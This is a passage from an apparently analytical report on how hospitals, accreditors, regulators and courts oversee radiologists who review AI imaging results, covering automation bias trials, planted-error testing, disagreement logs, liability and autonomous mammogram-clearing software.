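An imprecise test can still be useful if a hospital only wants to find reviewers who do very badly. Suppose it plants 20 errors and requires a reviewer to catch at least 12. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average would pass about 89% of the time, and one who catches 40% would pass about 6% of the time. NHS readers caught close to 70% of the cancers the software had missed when they read without AI, and close to 40% when they read with it. A reviewer who catches 50% on average would pass about a quarter of the time, so the hospital should retest people near the pass mark before it restricts their work.

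Planting many errors in a short test makes it less realistic. If 20 of 100 cases contain AI errors, readers will soon become suspicious. Lowering the share to 5% while keeping 20 errors would require 400 cases. At 39 seconds each, the average reading time in the German PRAIM study, each session would take more than four hours. Spreading the cases over a year, as England's diabetic eye screening programme does with its monthly tests, would make this manageable.

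The organisers would also have to replace cases regularly, since readers may remember them. After a software update, old cases may test reviewers on errors that the software no longer makes.

### Whether training reduces automation bias

There is little evidence that training helps radiologists catch AI errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that the warning videos they tested made no significant difference, but they split 92 participants into seven groups of about 13, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Across the whole experiment, radiologists gave the right answer 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong.

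Longer tutorials can teach radiologists more about a product. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave 20 Dutch radiologists and trainees a tutorial on software that detects lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Three example scans showed obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules that the software had missed. Half the participants also had to answer questions and received feedback.

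The participants' average score on a quiz about the software's abilities rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. They then each read seven scans, first alone and then with AI. The AI led them to change their advice on follow-up in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of these changes corrected wrong advice, and one made correct advice wrong. The version with questions and feedback did not raise quiz scores significantly more than the simpler one, or change how often participants acted on the AI's results.

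Because everyone received a tutorial, the experiment cannot show whether a tutorial reduces automation bias. The researchers also did not plant errors, so they had few chances to see whether participants would follow bad advice. A score of 11 out of 11 on the quiz would have shown that a radiologist knew the software could miss nodules, but not that she would notice a missed nodule.

Practice on real mistakes seems more promising. Before the NHS arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, the software's manufacturer gave the 22 readers a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases. Each case showed the software's decision and whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. Only one reader had used AI before. Nobody can tell how much the training helped, because all the readers had the same training. They still later overruled some of the software's correct alerts.

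Several radiologists want more training in catching AI errors. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan recommends lessons on common AI failures and discussion of cases in which the reader and the AI disagreed, as AuntMinnieEurope reports. The American College of Radiology suggests that hospitals collect examples of AI misinterpretations for teaching. Both ideas are sensible, but they should be tested in a trial that randomly assigns some readers to the training and then gives all readers the same wrong AI results. The trial should also check whether trained readers reject more correct results, since practising only on failures could make them too suspicious.

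The best-known trial of AI-trained doctors comes from outside imaging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how, in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using large language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice on every case, while the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six.

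Doctors who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, doctors given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

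The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference does not isolate the harm from wrong advice. The Cologne mammography experiment had the same limitation.

A warning about a specific answer may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, again with wrong advice on three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each answer, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 points higher (95%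 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light probably helped because other software had already checked the advice. The trial cannot confirm this, because the same doctors received both aids. A hospital could do something similar by running a second imaging product and warning the radiologist when the two disagree. But the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and these may have been easier for other models to detect than the errors AI makes by itself. The radiologist would also get no warning if both products missed the same faint tumour.

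Making errors easier to correct might also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people who labelled data with AI assistance were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A radiologist who can accept a draft report with one click but has to retype a paragraph to change it may also be tempted to leave errors in. A test of whether reviewers catch errors should therefore use the same screens and buttons as their ordinary work.

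### Planting test cases in everyday work

Airport security tests screeners while they work. An X-ray machine can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message shows that it was a test, and if she misses it, a message shows that she did. Supervisors can then see how often each screener finds the planted weapons.

A breast screening programme could do something similar by adding an old mammogram, with a known cancer and a wrongly low AI score, to a reader's daily list. If it planted one such case in every 200 readings, someone who read 5,000 cases a year would see 25 planted errors, compared with about eight natural misses at the rate used earlier. The estimate of how often she caught errors would still be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Pooling the 500 results from 20 such readers would give a rate for the whole programme that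 was uncertain by about four points, before allowing for differences between readers and cases.

The extra reading would take each person only about 16 minutes a year. Making the cases convincing would take more work, because a radiologist might suspect that a case is a test if the woman has no earlier mammograms or the image comes from a machine the clinic no longer uses.

Planted cases could also change how people read scans. At a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, a reader would normally see about 30 cancers a year, so 25 planted ones would nearly double that number. She might search more carefully and find more real cancers, or she might recall more healthy women. Either way, the test would measure how she reads when she knows some cases are planted, so her results might not apply to a clinic without them.

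The main safety risk is that staff could act on a test result as if it were real. The programme would have to withdraw the test case before anyone sent a letter, booked a biopsy or added the result to the cancer statistics. Even with that safeguard, a test in an emergency department could be dangerous, because a radiologist who stops to examine an invented stroke patient may delay treatment for a real one.

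Altering the AI's result to test a reviewer would be much harder to defend on a current patient's scan than on an old one. If the reviewer followed the false result and the safeguard meant to catch the error failed, the hospital would have caused the missed diagnosis. Old cases avoid this risk because doctors already know what was wrong with the patient.

Radiologists should know in advance that the programme plants test cases, who will see their results and whether a poor score could affect their job. Otherwise, they could reasonably regard the scheme as secret surveillance. They do not need to know which cases are tests. The programme would also need a lawful basis for using former patients' images, and should remove names and other identifying details from them.

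Some radiologists may object even if they have agreed to take part. A radiologist who sees an unusual finding might wonder whether it is a test and hesitate before phoning a surgeon. The programme could reduce this danger by telling radiologists to treat every case as real and revealing each test as soon as they submit their answer.

Organisers who consider these risks too great could put the same cases in a separate, clearly labelled session. No false patient would enter the clinical system, and nobody would have to deceive the readers. But the readers would know that the software's output might contain planted errors, so they would probably catch more of the errors than they do on an ordinary working day.

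## How hospitals, accreditors, professional regulators and courts oversee reviewers

Hospitals do not appear to test radiologists by planting AI errors, so they rely on ordinary supervision to identify reviewers who have stopped checking the software. Hospital managers, accreditors, professional regulators and courts each provide part of that supervision. Managers also decide how much time reviewers have and whether they can do anything about software that keeps making mistakes.

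### Credentialing and peer review

A US hospital checks a radiologist's licence, training, certification and record before she starts work. It then grants her "privileges", or permissions to perform named tasks, and repeats the check every few years. A hospital could make training in its AI software a condition of the privilege to read mammograms. The American College of Radiology expects practices to ensure that credentialed users apply AI within their scope of practice, but its practice parameter does not describe a separate privilege for reading with AI.

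In peer review, radiologists assess colleagues' finished work. In RADPEER, a College programme, a radiologist who opens a new scan also scores a colleague's report on the patient's previous one. The lowest score means she agrees with the report. Higher scores mean the colleague made an understandable miss, or one that most radiologists would have avoided. Some departments prefer "peer learning", in which colleagues discuss instructive mistakes without scoring anyone.

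Random checks include few of the cases that matter most for overseeing AI use, such as cancers the software misses. Suppose a hospital re-reads 500 of a radiologist's screening mammograms, and the software misses 16 cancers in every 10,000 examinations. The sample will contain 0.8 of those cancers on average, with a 45% chance of containing none. If it does contain one, the colleague re-reading that mammogram may see the same low AI score and make the same mistake as the radiologist.

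Peer learning is better for teaching because it can use a single striking case. But someone has to notice the error first and be willing to bring it to the meeting.

### What the 2026 practice parameter adds

The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its Council had approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in May 2026. Under the College's usual timetable, the parameter took effect on 1 October. It gives practices detailed advice on supervising AI, though the College states that it is not a legal standard of care.

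A practice should set up a governance group to choose, test, monitor and, when necessary, retire its AI software. The group needs at least one physician and should exclude anyone with a stake in the product under discussion, such as its developer. The practice also keeps an inventory of each product's version, installation date, test results and users' training records.

Before full use, the practice tests the software on its own patients' images, a step called local acceptance testing. It decides in advance what performance it will accept. It can run the test in a "sandbox" cut off from patient care, or by giving the software to a few users first.

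Acceptance testing checks the software, not the people who review its output, but it also identifies local cases that the software got wrong. Radiologists at the practice could read those cases with and without the software's output. This would test how well they catch its errors and would take little extra work.

The College has put two texts of the parameter online, and they differ on several points that affect reviewers.

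| Subject | Text on the College's document site | Draft resolution for the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Encouraged after the software has been in use for some time | Required after each change of version or intended use |
| Acceptances and overrides | Practices "may" monitor them | Practices should log them in a standard form |
| Switching the software off | The governance group oversees its withdrawal | Practices should also decide who can take it offline |

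The approved parameter is probably closer to the resolution, because the American College of Radiology's announcement mentions "stop rules" for unsafe software, which appear only in the resolution. The resolution also limits qualified end-users to physicians, while the other text accepts any licensed practitioner. But the College marked the resolution as not for citation, so a hospital should not treat its stricter wording as settled.

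The fourth premise is incomplete without someone who has the authority to take software offline. A radiologist who can only override results one at a time has to keep correcting the same fault, and colleagues on other shifts may not know about it.

The resolution's examples of reasons to stop the software all concern children. They include a large fall in accuracy and override rates that stay high, but not an unusually low override rate. None of the examples would therefore apply to a department whose radiologists had stopped checking the software.

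### Reading a disagreement log

A useful log records the software's result, the radiologist's report and what doctors later learned about the patient. These four invented entries are for chest CT scans.

| Software | Radiologist | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Suspicious nodule | Biopsy finds cancer | Correct override |
| Suspicious nodule | Normal | Scan a year later shows an unchanged blood vessel | Correct override |
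| Suspicious nodule | Normal | Nodule has grown six months later, and biopsy finds cancer | Wrong override |
| Normal | Normal | Biopsy finds cancer eight months later | Both missed it |

The last entry is the one a hospital most needs to judge its reviewers, but a log of only disagreements would omit it.

An override rate means little without this later evidence. Suppose two hospitals each have a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans with AI and overrides the AI 20 times.

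| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 25 | 100 |
| Errors the radiologist corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Correct results she wrongly overrode | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Error-catching rate | 72% | 18% |
| Wrong results after review | 9 | 84 |

Hospital A has good software and an attentive reviewer, while Hospital B has poor software and a reviewer who misses most of the software's errors. If both hospitals followed up every override, their results would look the same, because 18 of the 20 overrides were right at each hospital.

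To tell them apart, the hospitals also have to check cases where the radiologist agreed with the software. In a random sample of 100 such cases, Hospital A would expect to find about one error and Hospital B about eight. If each hospital investigated further after finding four or more errors, Hospital B would do so about 97% of the time and Hospital A less than 1%.

In breast screening, a sample of that size would be almost useless. If the software misses 16 cancers per 10,000 women and the reviewer catches half of them, only about one in 1,150 of the results that both call normal would be a missed cancer. A programme should instead start with the women who later develop cancer and look up what the software and the radiologist each reported. It can do this only if it still has the log, and the EU requires logs to be kept for only six months at minimum.

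A log that counts only overrides with a known outcome will contain mostly cases in which the radiologist overrode a normal AI result. She usually orders another test in those cases, so the hospital soon learns whether she was right. When she dismisses a mark made by the AI, the patient may not have another scan for years.

### Whether Assess-AI measures reviewers

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI to monitor AI software after hospitals have installed it. Hospitals submit the software's results along with radiology reports, after removing patients' identities from the reports. Commercial language models extract the findings from each report, and the registry uses these findings as a "surrogate ground truth", according to the College's support pages. It then calculates how often the software and the report agree.

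The American College of Radiology gives hospitals these agreement rates alongside national benchmarks and figures from similar facilities. A hospital could learn, for example, that results from its software for detecting brain haemorrhage differ from reports twice as often as results from the same product do elsewhere. It would then have good reason to check its scanners or settings.

The rates are much less informative about reviewers. A reviewer who copied every AI result into her report would have a 100% agreement rate. Hospitals A and B would both show 98% agreement, although the software's true accuracy is 97.5% at Hospital A and 90% at Hospital B. The College also offers a tool for investigating disagreements locally, but at Hospital B it would find only the 20 overrides and miss the 82 software errors that the radiologist accepted.

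Agreement between the radiologist and the software is more informative when the radiologist has not seen the software's finding, or has seen only that the scan moved up the worklist. Radiologists may work this way with some triage products in the registry, which covers brain haemorrhage, collapsed lungs and blocked arteries in the brain. In May 2026, the College's list of the registry's uses included breast density but not cancer detection on mammograms.

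Extracting findings from reports also introduces errors. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language models analysed reports on 29,766 head CT scans to assess software that detects brain haemorrhage. The best two reached an area under the curve of only 0.78. Newer models may do better, but even perfect extraction would reproduce any mistakes in the radiologist's report.

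The College describes Assess-AI as a service for facilities and developers, and the measures it lists do not include how often each radiologist catches errors. Cook, who chairs the College's informatics commission, writes in a 2026 column that hospitals use the results to decide whether to update a product or take it offline.

Agreement rates can still give early warning of a sudden change. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues found in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* that tracking agreement together with image quality and the distribution of the software's results is feasible. The distribution is useful because it does not depend on reviewers. If a product that usually flags 8% of scans starts flagging 20%, the hospital can see the change even if its radiologists accept every flag.

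### What the Royal College asks departments to monitor

British radiology departments have more explicit advice about checking patients' outcomes. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists recommends comparing the software's output with pathology results or the patient's final outcome, where possible. Departments may use the radiologist's report or later imaging instead. The college also recommends tracking how often people and AI disagree, and assessing the effect on patients.

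Each department should name someone to run this monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. Since October 2024, an amendment to IR(ME)R has also required departments to keep a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, listing the current version and the year it was installed. The register would help a department work out which version a radiologist was using when she missed a cancer.

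The guidance divides monitoring into people, process and product. Under "people", departments check whether everyone using the AI does so as intended. An earlier consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, was more specific, telling departments to check whether staff relied on AI too much or disregarded it. Neither version gives a formula for measuring this in an individual.

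One of the draft's case studies shows that staff other than radiologists can make omission errors. An emergency department used software to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the reading list. The manufacturer had not designed the software for children, so it did not prioritise the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but told nobody because she assumed the software would flag it. A radiologist found it several hours later. The department then moved all children's head scans to the top of the list, whatever they showed.

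An error-catching test for radiologists would not have prevented that delay. The radiographer had seen the problem but did not know the software's limits. Better training or a rule to phone the radiologist might have helped.

The draft also describes an audit that could measure reviewers with a small change. The department first runs the software in "shadow mode", which means that radiologists cannot see its results, and then repeats the audit with the results visible. The draft uses the first phase to find cases of collapsed lung that radiologists missed and the software would have caught:

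> enhanced detection rate = extra cases the software found ÷ all confirmed cases

A department could also count how many of the software's misses radiologists catch. Suppose the software missed 20 collapsed lungs in shadow mode and radiologists found 15 of them. If it missed another 20 after going live and radiologists found only eight, the share they caught would have fallen from 75% to 40%. The two groups of patients might differ in difficulty, and 20 cases is a small number, but such a large fall would justify a closer look.

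To do this well, the department would have to find cases that everyone missed. The draft's fuller audit compares the software with reports and sends only the disagreements to an expert, so it would count a collapsed lung that both missed as a correct normal result.

The College also recommends practice in a simulated setting, where staff can learn to override wrong results without risk to patients. This is closer to training in catching errors than a lecture is, but the guidance does not set a pass mark or number of cases.

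### How much time reviewers have

Reviewers cannot do much with authority to override AI if they have only seconds to look at each image. In *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging on Radiologist Workload* (2015), McDonald and colleagues found that radiologists at a large American medical centre had to interpret about 16 CT and MRI images a minute by 2010, up from about three in 1999. That left less than four seconds per image. The time per patient was longer, because a single CT scan can contain hundreds of images, many of them similar.

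Reading scans too quickly can cause mistakes even without AI. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal pace and at twice that pace. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a hospital could lose much of the benefit of good software if it shortened reading times too far.

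Time is probably a smaller obstacle in breast screening than in emergency radiology. At the 39 seconds per reading in the German PRAIM study, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year spends about 54 hours on them. Doubling that time would add about 54 hours per reader, which a programme could accommodate if AI had removed thousands of other readings. An emergency radiologist with a queue of urgent scans is less able to slow down, because another patient may be waiting for treatment.

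The Royal College of Radiologists' workload survey suggests that AI does not necessarily free up this time. The College also reports that 69% of British radiology departments were using AI by 2024, so many already face this problem.

The screening and AI rules described earlier do not set a minimum time per reading. A hospital could use the times its viewing software records to look for unusually fast reviewers, but reviewers could easily evade a strict minimum by leaving an image open. The hospital would learn more by comparing reading times with later diagnoses to see whether its fastest reviewers miss more disease.

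### Accrediting a hospital's use of AI

Accreditors could pressure hospitals that neglect this work. On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. It will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The College will assess how a facility governs and tests its software, trains staff and monitors performance. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

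The College already runs a less formal scheme called ARCH-AI, launched in June 2024. Facilities attest to their own compliance, according to the American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI* page. The College expects to retire the scheme once accreditation is available, as Radiology Business reported in *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. Formal accreditation should be a stronger check if outside assessors look at the logs and test results instead of accepting a facility's word that it has them.

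The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification in 2026. It covers governance, data management, bias and safety monitoring, but does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, became the first to earn it, according to the network's announcement, *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). The certification also covers the network's staff training.

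| Scheme | Who receives approval | Test of reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH-AI | A radiology facility | None |
| ACR AI Accreditation | A radiology facility | None announced |
| Joint Commission certification | A healthcare organisation | None announced |
| American Board of Radiology certification | An individual radiologist | None, though she must pass an examination in radiology |

A facility could meet every organisational standard, with complete training records and minutes of its governance group's meetings, while one of its radiologists accepted nearly all of the software's errors. A radiologist could also be excellent at catching errors in a hospital with no inventory, no log and no way to switch the software off.

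An accreditor can connect the two by making facilities responsible for individual readers. American mammography law already makes facilities responsible for readers' training and reading volume. The College could also require each facility to show that it has tested its reviewers on the software's errors. The ten pilot sites would be a sensible place to measure the cost of this testing and check whether a reviewer's result varies much between attempts.

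### What professional regulators expect

Medical regulators generally hold doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, does so under its ordinary professional standards, and it also requires doctors to work within their competence when they use AI.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, an association of American licensing boards, took a similar position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It regards physicians as ultimately responsible for their use of AI and expects them to apply their own judgement to its output. The federation's advice does not bind the state boards, which decide individual cases under their own states' laws.

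These statements make it hard for a doctor to blame a bad decision on the software, but they do not help a regulator discover the decision. A regulator usually acts after a complaint or an employer's report, and looks for serious or repeated failings. If a radiologist misses four extra cancers a year because she trusts the software too much, each patient may know only about their own missed diagnosis, and her employer may not connect the four cases.

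In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals and, in England, social workers. In its evidence to the national commission on healthcare AI, it called the current law on liability insufficient (Professional Standards Authority, 2026). It wants incident reports to separate faults in a product from problems with how people used it, such as poor training or a misunderstanding of the output.

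That distinction would help regulators decide whether to pursue a manufacturer, a hospital or a doctor. But it is hard to draw when the software and the radiologist missed the same tumour. If the hospital's log records that the radiologist changed a correct first opinion, that would at least suggest that the software misled her.

### Liability when both miss a cancer

British courts have given little guidance on AI so far, and the Authority's evidence cites no disciplinary case against a clinician over it. It cites an analysis by Kit Fotheringham and Helen Smith, who conclude that courts in England and Wales would probably hold the clinician solely negligent even if a software defect had contributed to the harm. They propose detailed professional guidance and a common fund to share the risk.

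*Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, an older case about human screeners, may indicate how a court would treat a missed abnormality. Women developed cervical cancer after screeners reported their smears as negative. Expert witnesses disagreed about how a competent screener would have classified the cells, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence, reasoning that a screener should not report a slide as negative without being absolutely confident that it was.

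A strict court could apply similar reasoning to a radiologist who relied on a low AI score and passed a mammogram with a visible abnormality. But requiring absolute confidence for every mammogram would be unworkable, because normal breasts often contain ambiguous shadows. A radiologist who recalled every woman whose mammogram left some doubt would cause many unnecessary tests.

In the United States, the College's parameter states that both practices and their physicians bear responsibility and liability for care in which they use AI. The parameter would not bind a court, but it gives the hospital a reason to take supervision seriously. This matters because a radiologist cannot decide alone to keep logs for three years or hire enough colleagues.

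The person at fault often does not pay the damages. NHS trusts normally cover claims over their employees' work, and American physicians usually have malpractice insurance. A claim can still cause a radiologist months of stress and damage her career, so she has an incentive to avoid one even when she is covered.

### How mock jurors treat disagreement with AI

Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly if she overruled software that turned out to be right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Just because you're paranoid doesn't mean they won't side with the plaintiff* (2024). They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied what they told each participant about AI. The table shows how many sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of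 care.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the abnormality, participants were clearly more likely to blame the radiologist. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed her about as often as when no AI was involved. Telling participants the AI's error rates substantially reduced blame for the brain bleed. The reductions for lung cancer were smaller and could be due to chance.

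Participants read a short written case and answered alone. They did not see the scan, hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, any of which could change a verdict. The experiment is better evidence that people judge overrides harshly than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

If real jurors react in the same way, radiologists have a legal incentive to accept the software's flags. Dismissing marked spots that each have a one in 200 chance of being cancer spares 199 healthy women further tests for each cancer missed, but only the missed cancer is likely to lead to a lawsuit. Two of the Munich radiologists described this pressure.

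The experiment suggests no matching incentive to search an image that the software has called normal. A radiologist who misses a cancer in such an image faces roughly the same blame as she would without AI, and possibly less if her lawyer can show that the software's normal results are nearly always right. Yet the NHS readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they used AI than when they read without it.

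Hospitals could reduce the pressure to accept every flag by keeping accurate records of false alarms. Based on the pooled accuracy figures used earlier, about 94% of the software's flags in breast screening would be false. Nobody has shown how jurors would respond to a rate that high, but it would help explain why a competent radiologist dismisses most flags.

### Whether liability makes reviewers more careful

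The case for holding reviewers liable is that inspectors cannot monitor how closely a radiologist examines each scan, but a court can judge her work after something has gone wrong. That prospect may make her look again before she accepts a normal result. Patients also need someone to compensate them, and excusing reviewers whenever they agreed with the software would encourage them to accept its findings.

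Liability changes how doctors practise. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty American service members, who could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care, measured by its cost, when patients could not sue. The researchers found no measurable harm to patients' health.

The evidence from mammography is weaker still. In *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* (2005), Elmore, Taplin and colleagues surveyed American radiologists and compared their answers with their mammogram readings. Many said that fear of lawsuits made them recommend more tests. But neither past malpractice claims nor worry about them was significantly linked to how often radiologists recalled women or raised false alarms.

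Deterrence also depends on patients discovering mistakes and suing. Localio and colleagues (1991) examined hospital care in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. A reader who misses four cancers a year that the software also missed would face one claim in about 12 years, even if every miss were negligent and 2% led to claims. The real rate may be higher because missed breast cancer is a common reason for suing American radiologists, but a claim would still be a poor measure of how well she has been reading recently.

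English law filters out more cases by requiring the patient to prove that the mistake caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's failure to investigate a lump delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and cut his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived long term even with prompt treatment.

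The objection to relying on liability is strongest for mistakes a reviewer does not know she is making. The threat of a lawsuit can make a radiologist who skips images to finish early slow down, but one who misses a faint tumour after seeing a low AI score already believes she has looked properly. Punishing her may lead her to recall more healthy women without helping her find the next tumour.

Reviewers should answer for choices they control, such as signing a report without opening the images. The hospital is better placed to answer for impossible workloads, missing logs and a failure to test its staff. Dividing responsibility this way would not settle every case, since a radiologist may be both overworked and careless, but it would give the hospital a financial reason to provide the time and information that careful review requires.

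Fear of blame can also stop reviewers from reporting errors that supervisors need to know about. The Professional Standards Authority calls for no-fault reporting of AI errors when professionals have worked within their competence and used the product as intended. A radiologist who realises that the software led her to miss a cancer may be the only person who knows. If she could lose her job for reporting it, the hospital may never learn that other reviewers are making the same mistake.

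## Whether to license the reviewer, the software or both

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent errors that radiologists do not know they are making. Regulators can instead demand more of the reviewer or the software, or let the software handle some images without a reviewer.

### What each approach assumes

The American College of Radiology relies mainly on the reviewer, and its draft law would restrict imaging AI to qualified end-users. This restriction makes patients safer only if qualified users catch more of the software's errors than other people would, and the evidence that they do is weak for cases where the software has missed a cancer. The restriction also depends on hospitals being able to find enough qualified users.

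The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the British government in September 2026, concentrated on the software and the organisations that use it. It wants products to be introduced gradually and monitored for as long as they are in use. This approach assumes that monitoring will reveal a fault before it harms many patients.

Vara, the Berlin company whose software the PRAIM study tested, wants to remove the reviewer from the easiest cases. It argues that screening programmes cannot keep reading every mammogram twice when about 97% are normal and radiologists are scarce. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar position after an experiment in which radiologists made poor use of AI predictions. Both proposals depend on a reliable way to identify the images that software can handle alone.

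A programme could combine these approaches. It could test its reviewers, monitor its software and still let the software clear the least suspicious images.

### Software that already works alone

| Product | Authorisation | What it decides alone | When a clinician takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | US, 2018 | Whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | After a positive result or unusable photographs |
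| ChestLink | EU, 2022 | That a chest X-ray is normal | Whenever the software does not call the X-ray normal |
| Vara | EU, 2026 | That a screening mammogram is normal | Whenever the software does not call the mammogram normal, or when a site's results move outside set limits |

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A staff member at a primary care practice photographs the patient's retinas, and the software then recommends seeing a specialist, retesting in a year or taking better photographs.

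Before the FDA authorised the software, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. If a practice tested 1,000 people, 240 of whom had the eye disease, the software would miss about 31 of them and refer about 71 people without it. No reviewer would catch the 31 missed cases, but many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, and the next annual test might detect the disease.

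The authorisation covers adults who have no existing diagnosis of retinopathy, and a negative result does not rule out other eye diseases. The manufacturer carries malpractice insurance for the software's errors, as the American Medical Association has asked all developers of autonomous AI to do since 2019. The FDA later cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

ChestLink, made by Oxipit, gained European clearance to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, as The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. It issues a report only when it finds nothing abnormal. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. ChestLink wrongly cleared 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It kept its miss rate low by passing most normal X-rays to a person, and would have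 removed 8% of the radiologists' work. European certificates last no more than five years, so Oxipit would have to renew a 2022 certificate by 2027.

In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route to market for autonomous AI, according to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that nobody had research-based criteria for showing that this kind of software works across different hospitals.

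Under the FDA's newer decisions on report-drafting software, a radiologist would still check each draft. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that by June 2026 two products that draft chest X-ray reports had received the agency's "breakthrough" designation. The designation speeds up review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

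### The first certificate for clearing mammograms

Vara's certificate, announced in September 2026, is the first for software that reports a mammogram as normal without a radiologist. The software is in risk class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high. The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. Each country's screening guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software this way, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

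The company cites PRAIM as its main evidence, but The Next Web notes that PRAIM tested software working alongside radiologists. The closest evidence for autonomous use is the PRAIM team's recalculation, in which leaving the examinations tagged "normal" unread would have meant missing 20 cancers. The actual number might be higher, since the tags may have made radiologists less attentive.

Vara attributes the certificate more to its monitoring system, ATMON, than to the accuracy of its algorithm. ATMON tracks each site's mammography machines, daily results, recall rate and cancer detection rate. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

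This kind of monitoring should work well for some faults and badly for others. A site might screen 20,000 women a year, 120 of whom have cancer that the programme would normally find. PRAIM's software tagged about 59% of examinations as normal. If a new X-ray machine raised that share to 65% at this site, the change would stand out within a month, because chance would rarely move the monthly figure by more than two or three percentage points.

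If an update made the software overlook one uncommon type of tumour that accounts for a tenth of cancers, the share of normal results would hardly change. The site would find 12 fewer cancers over a year, but the yearly number varies by about 11 by chance alone. Occasional human checks would not help much either. If radiologists had read a random 5% of the examinations that PRAIM's software tagged as normal, they would have found about one of the 20 cancers.

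Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software cleared 59% of women and two people read the rest, the site would need about 16,400 readings a year instead of 40,000. A programme that had cut its staff to match would need 2.4 times as many readings to return to full reading, probably from people who had lost practice at reading scans of healthy breasts.

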